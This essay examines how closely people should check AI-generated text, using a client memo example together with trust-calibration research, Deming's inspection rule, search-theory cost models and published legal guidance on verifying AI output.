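# How much to check AI-generated content: matching verification to what an error would cost

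## Stakes, error rates and the cost of checking

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude write text on request, such as emails, summaries, reports, contracts and legal briefs. They run on large language models, programs that use patterns in their training material to predict how a text is likely to continue. Some of what they produce is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. The best-known kind is an invented court case. Anyone who uses these tools for work has to decide how closely to check the output.

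Checking can range from a light review, which is a single read-through for sense, tone and obvious mistakes with no sources open, to full verification, which compares every factual claim, quotation and citation with its source. That source must be independent of the AI's own text, so asking the tool whether it is sure does not count as verification. The usual advice is to read low-stakes drafts lightly but verify every citation, every legal statement and every claim about a particular company. Much of this may be right, but it relies on several assumptions about where errors occur, what consequences they have and who would notice them.

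### One memo, four quantities

Suppose an adviser asks an AI tool for a two-page memo to a client, a small manufacturer that wants to end a supply contract. The memo opens by greeting the client and stating the subject. It cites a court case to support the view that the client may end the contract. It gives the legally required notice period, say 60 days, and the client's revenue for last year, because the 60-day rule covers only companies below a certain size.

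A one-word rating of a memo's risk combines four separate quantities. The error rate is the share of outputs of a given kind, from a given tool, that contain an error that matters. The stakes are the time or money lost, or the harm done, if it becomes an escaped error, one still present when the adviser sends the memo. Visibility is the chance that a reader notices the error without opening a source. Checking time is the time needed to find out whether there is an error. The table gives rough judgements for three of these quantities.

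| Part of the memo | Cost of an escaped error | Visible in a light review? | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | Mild embarrassment | Usually | The read-through itself |
| Court citation | Advice with no support behind it | Rarely | A search to see that the case exists; a reading of the decision to see that it supports the point |
| Notice period | The client ends the contract too early and may owe damages | Only to someone who knows the rule | Finding the current law and confirming that it applies |
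| Revenue figure | The adviser applies the wrong rule; the client loses confidence | Not to the adviser, but at once to the client | A look at the client's accounts |

There is no column for the error rate because nobody can work it out just by thinking about the memo. Someone has to measure it for this tool and this kind of content.

Errors that look equally plausible can take very different amounts of time to catch. A wrong revenue figure may take a minute and a wrong notice period an hour. How easily an error is noticed also depends on the reader. The adviser can't tell from reading whether the client's revenue was 4.2 million or 2.4 million, but the client's finance director will spot the mistake immediately.

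Risk analysis normally separates how often errors occur, how severe they are and how likely they are to be detected. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies this division to legal AI and finds that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at single points in time, but not how bad the failures are or how easily a reader would catch them. The paper treats checking time separately, through the options a lawyer has when verification takes a lot of time. A lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts they can check, spend the time to verify everything, or verify what they can and accept the risk on the rest, which is what the usual advice amounts to.

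Casual talk about risk most often leaves out visibility, or how easy an error is to notice, which matters more with AI text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. A careless human draft often looks careless, but the adviser can learn very little from an AI draft's polish about whether the notice period is right.

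### Trust, reliance and calibration

How much the adviser checks will depend partly on how far she trusts the tool, and researchers studied trust in machines long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews studies of people working with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the machine provides. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and shortage of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, adds that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, an adviser with a memo due at five o'clock can think poorly of the tool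 and still send what it wrote.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an older experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew those instruments were always accurate, but still followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six.

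Yet when asked afterwards, these students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They gave those estimates after seeing it fail, so their opinion during the flights may have been higher. Still, having a poor opinion of a tool evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check it. Switching the aid off would not have helped either, because students who had it responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 of 100, against 84). These results come from students using joysticks, and the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals checking a draft.

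Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's actual capability on the task at hand. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds capability, leads to misuse. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, they call it distrust, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

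The most important words in that definition are "on the task in hand". Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust that follows its particular functions and modes, a property they call functional specificity. They also want trust to follow changes over time and circumstance. The adviser's trust in her AI tool should therefore vary by task. She might reasonably trust it a great deal to write a courteous opening, much less to recall a court case, and hardly at all to supply a client's revenue if nobody gave it the accounts.

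Matching checks to the task is harder with a chatbot than with an autopilot, which has named modes. A chatbot uses the same text box and the same even tone for every task, and nothing on the screen shows when it has moved from composing a greeting to recalling a precedent. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such breadth can create an "illusion of universal competence" which hides weaknesses in particular fields. Experience can mislead in the same way. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Her good record with the summaries is weak evidence of how well the tool will draft arguments. That record may also be out of date, because performance can change even within a named version of a model.

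### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Appropriate reliance, in Lee and See's sense, avoids both misuse and disuse. Later researchers have made the idea stricter and applied it case by case. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature does not define the term well. One common definition it gives is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting correct output is underreliance.

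Appropriate reliance, defined this way, consists of two rates: how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Combining them into one score can be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed correct advice 77.4% of the time and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time. Weighting the two rates by how often the AI was right gives combined scores of roughly 62% and 67%, so the second group looks better even though it caught fewer errors. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than either group.

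Raees and Papangelis point out that people who go along with an accurate system can perform well without relying on it appropriately, since they are merely complying. For the adviser, the measure to watch is how often she catches wrong output, because a tool that is nearly always right will make her record look good whatever she does, until a memo gives the wrong notice period.

She has an advantage over the pilot. As Williams puts it, a lawyer can examine the output before relying on it, so verification can replace trust. Once she has looked up the notice period, her opinion of the tool matters only for what she leaves unchecked.

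### Errors on the page and errors of absence

Checking everything in the memo can still miss what it leaves out. Williams divides the errors in AI-assisted legal drafts into two kinds. An error of commission is something false on the page, such as an invented case, a misquoted source or a wrong account of what a court decided. An error of omission is something the document needed but lacks, such as a controlling decision or a material fact.

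Suppose the four parts of the memo are all correct. The case exists and supports the advice, the law does require 60 days, and the revenue figure matches the accounts. But the client's contract requires 120 days, and the memo leaves that out. The adviser could check every sentence against its source and find nothing wrong, because no sentence mentions the contract's requirement. In Williams's view, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

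If an AI-generated memo on a supply contract leaves out the contract's own notice clause, an adviser who handles such contracts every week will probably ask about it, and a checklist might prompt a newcomer to do the same. In both cases the help comes from outside the memo, and reading the memo more slowly or a second time won't reveal the omission. An omission can therefore survive full verification as well as light review. Novices most need the tool's help, but they are also the least likely to know what is missing.

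Omission and commission also have an older meaning, which can cause confusion. Skitka uses the words for mistakes a person makes. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid. Williams uses them to describe the text. Both kinds of omission can occur together. If a draft leaves out the contract's notice clause and the adviser doesn't notice, the text contains an omission in Williams's sense and she has made an omission error in Skitka's. Williams's meaning is more useful for deciding how to check a document.

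### Ranking claims and ranking documents

Parts of the same document differ in error rate, in how easy errors are to spot and in how long they take to check, so a single risk rating doesn't describe them accurately. Many people still rate AI output by document, treating an internal email as low risk, a client memo as medium and a court filing as high. An adviser who therefore checks every part of a two-page client memo moderately spends too much effort on the greeting and too little on the notice period.

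Even a single citation is often too coarse a unit to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies five types of citation error from American court filings: the case may not exist, the case name and reference number may belong to different decisions, the page reference may be wrong, the quoted words may not appear in the decision, or the decision may not support the point even though everything else matches. In an example of the last type, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must show, but the case contained nothing on it.

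Checking a citation can therefore mean very different amounts of work. Searching a legal database quickly exposes an invented case, but finding out that a real case does not support the argument requires reading it. An adviser who stops after finding the case in the database has verified little more than its existence. Similarly, the AI checking system that Liu and colleagues tested reliably found invented cases and mismatched names but struggled with the other three types of error.

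The document as a whole still matters because where it will be used affects the stakes of everything in it. Williams notes that the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory research memo and a brief filed in court, and the same citation may appear in both. Ranking a document's claims, however carefully, also won't show what the document leaves out. The reasonable order is to ask first where the document will be used and what it must contain, and then to rank its claims.

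Ranking claims also takes work, because someone has to find them first. A greeting might include the words "as your agreement with Harlow runs until December", which is a company-specific claim (a statement about one organisation's policies, prices, contracts, figures or people). An adviser who has classed the opening paragraph as "drafting" may miss it.

### The usual advice as a hypothesis

Students on the course described in Gogovi's *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) verify every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates, but only a 25% sample of the information that a specialised tool extracts from papers it can access directly. Gogovi considers checking everything equally a poor use of time and a sign of undeveloped judgement. That principle follows well enough from what Lee and See say about particular functions. The specific rule depends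 on an error rate, and Gogovi's figure of 30–50% for bibliographic details comes from older studies. If that rate has fallen a long way, the case for checking every reference has to rest on the stakes instead.

The split between drafting and citations is best treated as a hypothesis that rests on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The first is that errors in ordinary drafting are rare, minor or easy to see. Serious errors that regularly slip through in routine prose would count against this. The second is that citations, legal statements and company-specific claims go wrong often enough, or with serious enough consequences, to justify a check each time. A citation error rate so low that checking takes more effort than it saves would count against this. The third is that people can tell the two kinds of content apart while reading, and that they then do the checking. If people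 check no harder when more is at stake, the advice could be sound in principle and still fail to protect anyone.

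## How much checking pays

A check is worth doing when the error rate multiplied by the loss from an uncaught error exceeds the time or money the check takes. Suppose the AI tool gets the client's revenue wrong in one memo out of twenty, and each wrong figure takes the adviser an hour to correct and apologize for. If she sends the memos unchecked, she loses an average of three minutes per memo. Checking the accounts takes one minute, so she should do it. If the tool got the figure wrong in only one memo out of two hundred, she would lose an average of 18 seconds per memo, and checking would take more time than it saved. She should check either all similar memos or none of them, because the option that takes less time on average is the same for each one.

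### A rule from factory inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out this rule for factories that buy parts. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) restates it from his book *Out of the Crisis*, a company should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product with a bad part in it. It should inspect no parts if the share of bad ones is below that ratio, and every part if the share is above it. Papadakis reviewed several manufacturing cases in 1985, also credited Deming with the rule, and found that practice in those cases followed it.

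One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid 30 cents to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so the break-even share was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, yet the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500, so the break-even share was 0.05%. Only 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, but checking every transaction was still cheaper.

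The rule is harder to apply to a memo than to a factory part. The television maker tests every finished set, so it finds any bad circuit before the set leaves and knows what the repair will cost. A memo has no equivalent test, so a wrong notice period may surface only months later, in a dispute, or never. Even in manufacturing, the cost of an error can be hard to state. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with Deming's logic but points out that most of the cost of accepting a bad part comes from damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

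The factory's inspection also catches every bad part, but many checks on text miss errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught seven of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. An escaped error would have to cost more than six times as much for this check to be worth the same effort as a perfect one. A light review of the notice period is also a weak check if the adviser doesn't know the rule.

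The rule also changes how to view spot checks. Gogovi's students verify a quarter of what a specialised tool extracts, which can directly remove only about a quarter of the errors. Baudin gives figures for a supplier that delivers lots of 1,000 parts, with three bad parts in a million. Without inspection, 99.6% of lots have no bad parts, and inspecting 260 parts in each lot raises that to 99.7%. A sample can still be used to measure the error rate, so a student who finds a mistake in her quarter has good reason to check the rest.

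### Checking as a search

The adviser can check the revenue figure with one look at the accounts. Checking whether a court decision supports the memo's advice takes longer, and the adviser can stop at any point. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this kind of checking as a search. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, prepared with substantial help from Claude, so it deserves some caution. But its mathematics comes from established search theory, which dates back to a 1946 US Navy report, and the central derivation is short enough to check by hand.

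If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each further stretch of five minutes catches 63% of whatever the earlier ones missed, so the returns shrink steadily.

Let q be the error rate, R the minutes it takes to repair an error once found, and c the minutes an escaped error costs, whoever pays them. Catching an error saves c − R. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is then

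V + qc − q(c − R)(1 − e^(−V/κ))

The first term is the checking time, the second is what errors would cost if the adviser caught none, and the third is what her catches save. She should carry on for as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute. At the start, the next minute saves q(c − R)/κ, and that figure decays by the factor e^(−V/κ) as she goes. If it is below one at the start, checking is not worth beginning. This gives the break-even error rate:

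break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)

It is Deming's ratio again, with the average search time in place of the inspection cost. Above the break-even rate, she should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute per minute, which gives

best checking time = κ ln(q / break-even error rate)

In the memo example, κ = 5 and R = 10 minutes throughout. The assumed value of c is 20 minutes for a misjudged opening, which takes a phone call to fix, and 600 minutes for a bad citation, which takes ten hours of redoing the advice. For a wrong notice period, c is assumed to be 5,910 minutes, nearly a hundred hours, so that c − R is exactly ten times as large as for the citation. The error rates in the table are for illustration only.

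| Part of the memo | Cost of an escaped error (minutes) | Break-even error rate | Best checking time at a 1% error rate | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 20 | 50% | None | None | None |
| Court citation | 600 | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 12.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Notice period | 5,910 | 0.085% | 12.3 min | 23.9 min | 29.3 min |

The opening's 50% break-even rate means that a search averaging five minutes per error isn't worth starting, not that the adviser should send the opening unread. She can spot a clumsy greeting almost at once, and if κ is half a minute instead of five, the break-even rate drops to 5%. A light review works well for errors like that, but it won't catch a wrong notice period, however long she reads.

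The stakes affect whether she should check much more than how long she should spend. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time is zero for the opening and about twelve minutes for the citation. The notice period has ten times as much at stake as the citation, but its best checking time is only 11.5 minutes longer. Once checking is worthwhile, any tenfold rise in c − R adds κ ln 10, or about 2.3κ, minutes, so a thousandfold rise adds about 35 minutes here. A contract worth millions is a very good reason to verify the notice period, but a weak reason to spend all day on it, provided the adviser is searching where the error would turn up.

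Lijo points out that if the adviser always spends the optimal amount of time checking, the share of memos that go out with a bad citation equals the break-even rate, 0.85%, whether the tool gets 30% of citations wrong or 2%. The better tool cuts her checking from 17.8 minutes to 4.3 but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. Fewer of her memos go out with errors only when the tool's error rate falls below 0.85%, the point at which she stops checking altogether. Nobody has tested this prediction on people. If it holds, a firm that buys a better model and lets its staff check less will save time but see no fall in complaints.

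### Overrating and underrating the tool

These sums are based on an adviser who knows the error rate. The table compares three advisers when the true rate for citations is 10%. One knows this, one believes the rate is 1%, and one assumes every citation is wrong. Each spends the amount of time checking that would be best if her belief were true. The last column gives the total cost of checking, repairs and the errors she misses.

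| Believed error rate | Checking time | Memos sent with a bad citation | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 1% (over-trust) | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 51.8 min |
| 100% (under-trust) | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 25.4 min |

Both mistaken advisers misjudge the error rate by a factor of ten, and both miss the best checking time by 11.5 minutes, but the over-trusting adviser loses 33.5 minutes per memo and the under-trusting one only 7. The over-trusting adviser saves 11.5 minutes of checking but lets through errors worth another 45 minutes. The under-trusting adviser spends 11.5 extra minutes checking and gets 4.5 of them back, because by then there is little left to find. In general, an adviser who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per memo, provided that both the true and the believed rate are above break-even.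 This loss is 6.7κ for over-trust by a factor of ten (m = 10) and 1.4κ for under-trust by the same factor (m = 1/10).

The over-trusting adviser also spends about twelve minutes less on each memo than her calibrated colleague, which looks good on a timesheet. Lijo proves that over-trust never adds time or reduces errors, whatever the shape of the search curve. The exact sizes of these effects depend on the curve's exponential form.

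Overestimating the error rate is the less harmful mistake only where checking is worth the time. Suppose one opening paragraph in ten goes wrong. An adviser who thinks it is one in a hundred skips the long check and loses nothing, because she would also skip it if she knew the true rate. If she distrusts every opening, she spends about three and a half minutes checking each one, and her expected loss per opening rises from two minutes to five.

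### Putting a price on an escaped error

The adviser can time her checks, but she will rarely know c. Lijo's break-even defect cost, where a "defect" is an error that matters, is the value of c at which a tool stops being worth using. It equals the minutes the tool saves per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors in every hundred tasks, its break-even defect cost is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with. The firm doesn't need to know c exactly, only whether it is above or below ten hours.

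Health economists have long used the same ratio to compare treatments, with money in place of minutes and health in place of errors. The ratio also applies to a tool that makes work slower but reduces errors, which is worth using when an error costs more than the break-even figure. Of the published studies of AI at work that Lijo reviews, he could compute the figure for only one, an experiment with consultants.

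We can use the same division to compare a light review with full verification. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page client brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six. She has saved 28 minutes and left two errors in place, or 14 minutes saved per error. Her light review was the better choice only if a wrong figure does less harm than the loss of 14 minutes' work. That might be true of some internal notes, but I doubt it is true of anything a client will act on.

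The number of extra errors is the hard part to measure. Timesheets record only the minutes, so someone has to audit finished work from both the light and the full review, without knowing which is which. If the auditor misses errors, skipping the full check looks safer than it is. For example, missing half the errors in both groups halves the measured difference and doubles the break-even defect cost.

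### How many clean drafts justify skipping the check

The adviser can stop checking citations once she knows the error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.85%. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in k audited drafts would be about 0.9915^k, which drops below 5% at k = 352. So if she audits 352 drafts and finds no errors, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below break-even. The number of drafts she needs to audit is roughly three divided by the break-even rate.

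For the notice period, the same calculation gives about 3,500 clean drafts. Raising the stakes tenfold therefore adds only 11.5 minutes to the check, but it takes ten times as many clean drafts to justify dropping it.

An adviser who writes five such memos a week would need 70 weeks to reach 352, while a firm with twenty such advisers could do it in under a month. Time matters because, as Williams notes, a tool's performance can change even within a named version, and a change makes the earlier count doubtful evidence. The drafts must also go through a real audit. A twelve-minute check misses about one error in twelve, which weakens the evidence slightly. A light review can't expose a plausible but wrong notice period, so a thousand light reviews that find no problem are no evidence that the notice periods were right. Many people's confidence in a tool probably rests on light reviews.

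The 95% bar is a convention, and the search model doesn't require it. An adviser who wants to minimise her average cost needs a best estimate of the error rate, not an upper limit she can be almost sure of. Baudin gets this estimate from a formula of Laplace's. If all error rates seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance of an error in the next draft after L clean ones is 1/(L + 2). Her estimate falls to the break-even rate after 116 clean drafts. An adviser deciding for herself might reasonably stop checking at about that point, though the number depends on the starting assumption. If she has to convince a partner or an insurer, 352 is the safer number.

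### Is a memo a sample of anything?

There is a serious objection to treating a memo like a circuit off a production line, as this reasoning does. The circuits come from one process that makes the same thing repeatedly. Papadakis explains that Deming's criterion assumes that control charts monitor that process continuously and that no batch comes from a period when it was out of control. An AI tool writes this memo once, about one client, in answer to one prompt. Whether the tool gets the notice period right may depend on the wording of the prompt or on how often its training material covered that area of law. It is not obvious what population the memo comes from, or what its error rate could be.

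A firm can estimate an error rate by auditing a group of similar drafts, such as all its memos on ending supply contracts under one country's law, written with the same version of the tool and the same template. The adviser can then apply that rate to the next memo of the same kind, much as an insurer applies an accident rate to the next driver. The rate is enough for choosing a checking policy, even though it can't show whether that particular memo is wrong.

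The reply has limits. Samani and Atkeson stress that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, so 352 error-free memos under domestic law are weak evidence that the first one under foreign law will be right. If the task type is defined narrowly, past memos will be more like the next one, but it takes longer to collect enough of them, and an adviser who handles five such contracts a year never will. Errors may also occur together. If the legal notice period changes from 60 days to 90 and the tool keeps writing 60, every later memo will be wrong, however good the earlier record.

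For this reason, a factory that chose "no inspection" still did some checking. SPC for Excel adds that a company must inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable, and a firm that drops routine checks of AI drafts would need to keep auditing some of them for the same purpose. A firm may also never reach the point where it can drop routine checks. In several of Papadakis's manufacturing cases, the process did not improve enough over a long period, and the factory had to keep inspecting every part indefinitely.

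### When someone else pays for the error

The calculations so far include all the time lost to an escaped error, whoever loses it. An employee may count only her own. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to a bad citation, but only 60 of them are the adviser's. Her break-even rate is then 5/50, or 10%, while the firm's is 0.85%. Even if she knows that the true error rate is 8%, she does best for herself by checking nothing, while the firm would want her to spend about eleven minutes checking each memo.

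In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build a general model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, use an AI system without checking the result, or use it and check. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the effort. The employer's gains and losses are usually larger, and it takes only part of the worker's effort into account. The worker picks the option that suits them best.

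Their illustrative numbers show how this can go wrong. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI system 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of its full weight. Suppose the worker is poor at checking and doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort. If the worker hands the task over and doesn't check the result, the lower success rate loses them 1.4 units but they save 2 units of effort, a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units and values the saved effort at 0.6, so ends up 2 units worse off. This result doesn't depend on bias or overconfidence.

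In the model, a small increase in checking skill can also switch a worker from doing everything by hand to handing everything over. This happens because, for a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed over, so the best choice is all or nothing. With the same illustrative numbers and a manual task that costs 1 unit, the switch comes at a checking skill of about 0.35 on the model's scale. Just above that level, the worker checks with about three-quarters of the maximum effort.

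The change in behaviour is large, but the success rate at that point falls only from 75% to about 74%. The damage is far greater when the worker delegates without checking. How abruptly workers switch also depends on the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost term that rises faster than the share delegated, workers delegate part of the work, and the change becomes gradual.

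More capable AI can make matters worse for a time, because it leads more people who check badly to delegate without checking. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking directly, where the employer can observe it, shrinks the range of cases in which AI lowers the quality of work. Training people to check often brings them up to standard more cheaply than training them to work faster.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to records of one clinician reading 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases, compared with 15 when using AI. The AI alone did so in 14. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. These results fit the pattern of faster but slightly worse work, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. They present the exercise to illustrate how to set the model's parameters, not as a test.

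### Making errors easier to find

A firm can also reduce κ, the time it takes to find an error. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations of an AI system's advice rarely help a person and the system do better together than either would alone, and that an explanation is useful when it lets the person verify the answer. In the memo example, if the tool adds that "the 60-day period applies because the client is a small company", the adviser has another sentence from the same source, which may be wrong in the same way. A link to the relevant section of the law lets her check the answer against an independent source.

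Lijo presents his model as a formal version of this argument, and the notice-period example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose c is still 600 minutes, the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and finding an error takes 60 minutes on average without a link and five with one. Without the link, the adviser does best to check for about 41 minutes, after which 10% of memos still go out with the wrong period. With the link, she checks for 16 minutes, and only 0.85% of memos go out wrong. Her expected total loss falls from about 103 minutes per memo to 23.

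Making a check easier can also lead to more checking. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, the hour-long search isn't worth doing, so 5% of memos go out wrong. With the link, she spends about nine minutes checking each memo and cuts that to 0.85%, though a manager who measured only her time would see her slow down. Lijo predicts that easier verification helps but has not tested it, so these figures come from the model, not from observing people.

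Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, also separates how routine a task is from how easily anyone can verify the result. Standard reports and boilerplate are routine, but a person still has to review them because no automatic test can establish that they are right. Software with a good set of tests is easier to verify. In Liang's model, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the output. This is consistent with Lijo's logarithm if a longer document has proportionally more places for an error and takes proportionally longer to search. For example, if a two-page memo has a 3% chance of an error and κ = 5, the best checking time is 6.3 minutes. For twenty pages with a 30% chance and κ = 50, it is 63 minutes.

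### Where the models fail

The search model allows at most one error that matters per draft, which is hard to defend for a long report. Liang notes that a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 37% of the time. A report with 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be correct, would have the same chance of being error-free. Lijo's model also assumes that repairs are sound and that the checker never raises a false alarm. A false alarm adds repair time without preventing an escaped error.

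Some of the results also depend on the exponential search curve. Lijo tried two other shapes, and the logarithmic rule for checking time failed under both, although over-trust still never produced slower or cleaner work. If the adviser stops at the first error she finds instead of reading for a set time, the escape rate is no longer quite constant. It is 0.84% when the tool is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better tool. The only test of the model so far used AI reviewers, not people.

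An average like c is a poor guide to rare disasters. It can be the same for an error that loses 600 minutes every time and one that usually does no harm but occasionally ruins the client, so the model gives the same result for both. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, even Deming accepted that inspecting everything may be necessary where safety is at risk. Samani and Atkeson also distinguish errors that matter even when they are rare, and recommend an independently verified mechanism to block them. For the adviser, this could be a rule that no client ends a contract until a second lawyer has read it, however good the tool's record.

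Omissions cause a different problem, because rereading the memo will almost never reveal the missing 120-day notice clause. κ is therefore very large, the break-even error rate rises above 100%, and the formula gives a best checking time of zero. That result is correct for rereading the memo, but it doesn't justify sending the memo without opening the contract.

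## Published rules that rank tasks by risk

The adviser can follow a published rule instead of working out a break-even rate for every part of a memo. Bar associations, courts, universities and standards bodies have written rules on how closely to check AI output, but few rank the same thing. The level of checking depends on the tool she used under one rule, the kind of task under another, and who will read the result under a third, so the same sentence can need a search of the law reports under one rule and a quick look under another.

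### When a lawyer may check less

The American Bar Association set the baseline for American lawyers in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. A lawyer must judge how much to check based on the tool and the specific task, because the opinion sets no tiers. She may check less if the tool was built for legal practice or performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if her "prior experience" with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage into its Opinion No. 267. An article in the National Law Review quotes the passage and calls the guidance wrong.

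The passage is weakest on tools built for legal practice. Williams cites a test by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Even the lower figure is twenty times the 0.85% break-even rate for the citation in the adviser's memo. The comparison is rough, because a wrong answer to a research question isn't the same as a bad citation, but it doesn't support checking a tool's output less because the tool is sold for legal work.

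Generating ideas is a disputed example too. An article from Bocconi University puts brainstorming in the high-risk group, along with explaining concepts and retrieving facts. It treats paraphrasing and translation as generally low-risk, because the tool only transforms text the user has already written. The two positions on brainstorming can be reconciled, because the risk depends on whether the ideas are checked before anyone relies on them. A lawyer who asks for possible arguments and then researches each one is already checking them, whereas an error could go unnoticed if she passed one on as an established point of law without that research.

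That leaves prior experience, which could mean very different things. A lawyer may have compared fifty of the tool's summaries with the original documents, or she may have used the tool for a year without hearing a complaint. Only the comparison gives her any evidence about errors that a reader can't spot from the summary alone.

### New York's rules for court papers and court staff

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added a new Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective June 1, 2026. Under Part 161, lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. Each court may also adopt a model rule requiring anyone who uses AI on a paper to review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material. Under the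 model rule, the signer certifies that this review took place, and the court may sanction a signer who does not comply.

The model rule has no tiers either, but for a different reason from the ABA opinion. It requires the same review for every AI-assisted paper, whatever the tool or the signer's experience with it. A "paper" is a brief, affidavit, pleading or other document that a lawyer or party prepares for a court. The rule therefore doesn't cover the adviser's memo to her client, but it would cover the same paragraphs if the dispute reached court and she pasted them into a brief.

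The rule is most explicit about the errors that are quickest to find. An invented case is plainly fictitious, but that word fits less well when a real decision doesn't support the argument. The signer still can't ignore such a mismatch, because under older rules the signature already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. But a lawyer who reads only the new wording could reasonably conclude that her job is to confirm that the cases exist.

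Judges and court employees work under a separate interim policy that does distinguish between tasks, published with the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). Staff may use approved AI products to help draft letters, speeches, policy memos and job descriptions, but must thoroughly review the output. General-purpose AI programs are "not suitable for legal writing and legal research", even when the court system hosts them privately. Staff may use the AI features in established legal research platforms, but should independently verify the content.

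The October 2025 version lists free ChatGPT among its approved products. Approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, so a clerk may be allowed to open ChatGPT but would still be wrong to research a point of law with it. Many workplaces keep a list of permitted AI tools, and staff could easily mistake such a list for a judgement about accuracy.

An employee can use an AI summary to get a basic understanding of a long document, but someone must check the summary against the original if other staff will rely on it or the court will release it to the public. The stakes rise with the number of people who will act on the summary, even if the text is the same. This check could also catch omissions if the checker reads the original for what the summary leaves out.

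Williams also reads the policy as treating translation and transcription tools as less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work. The October 2025 text contains no such ranking. It lists a translation program, Trados Studio, among the approved products, and its general duty to review applies to all generative AI output.

### Risk ratings for courts

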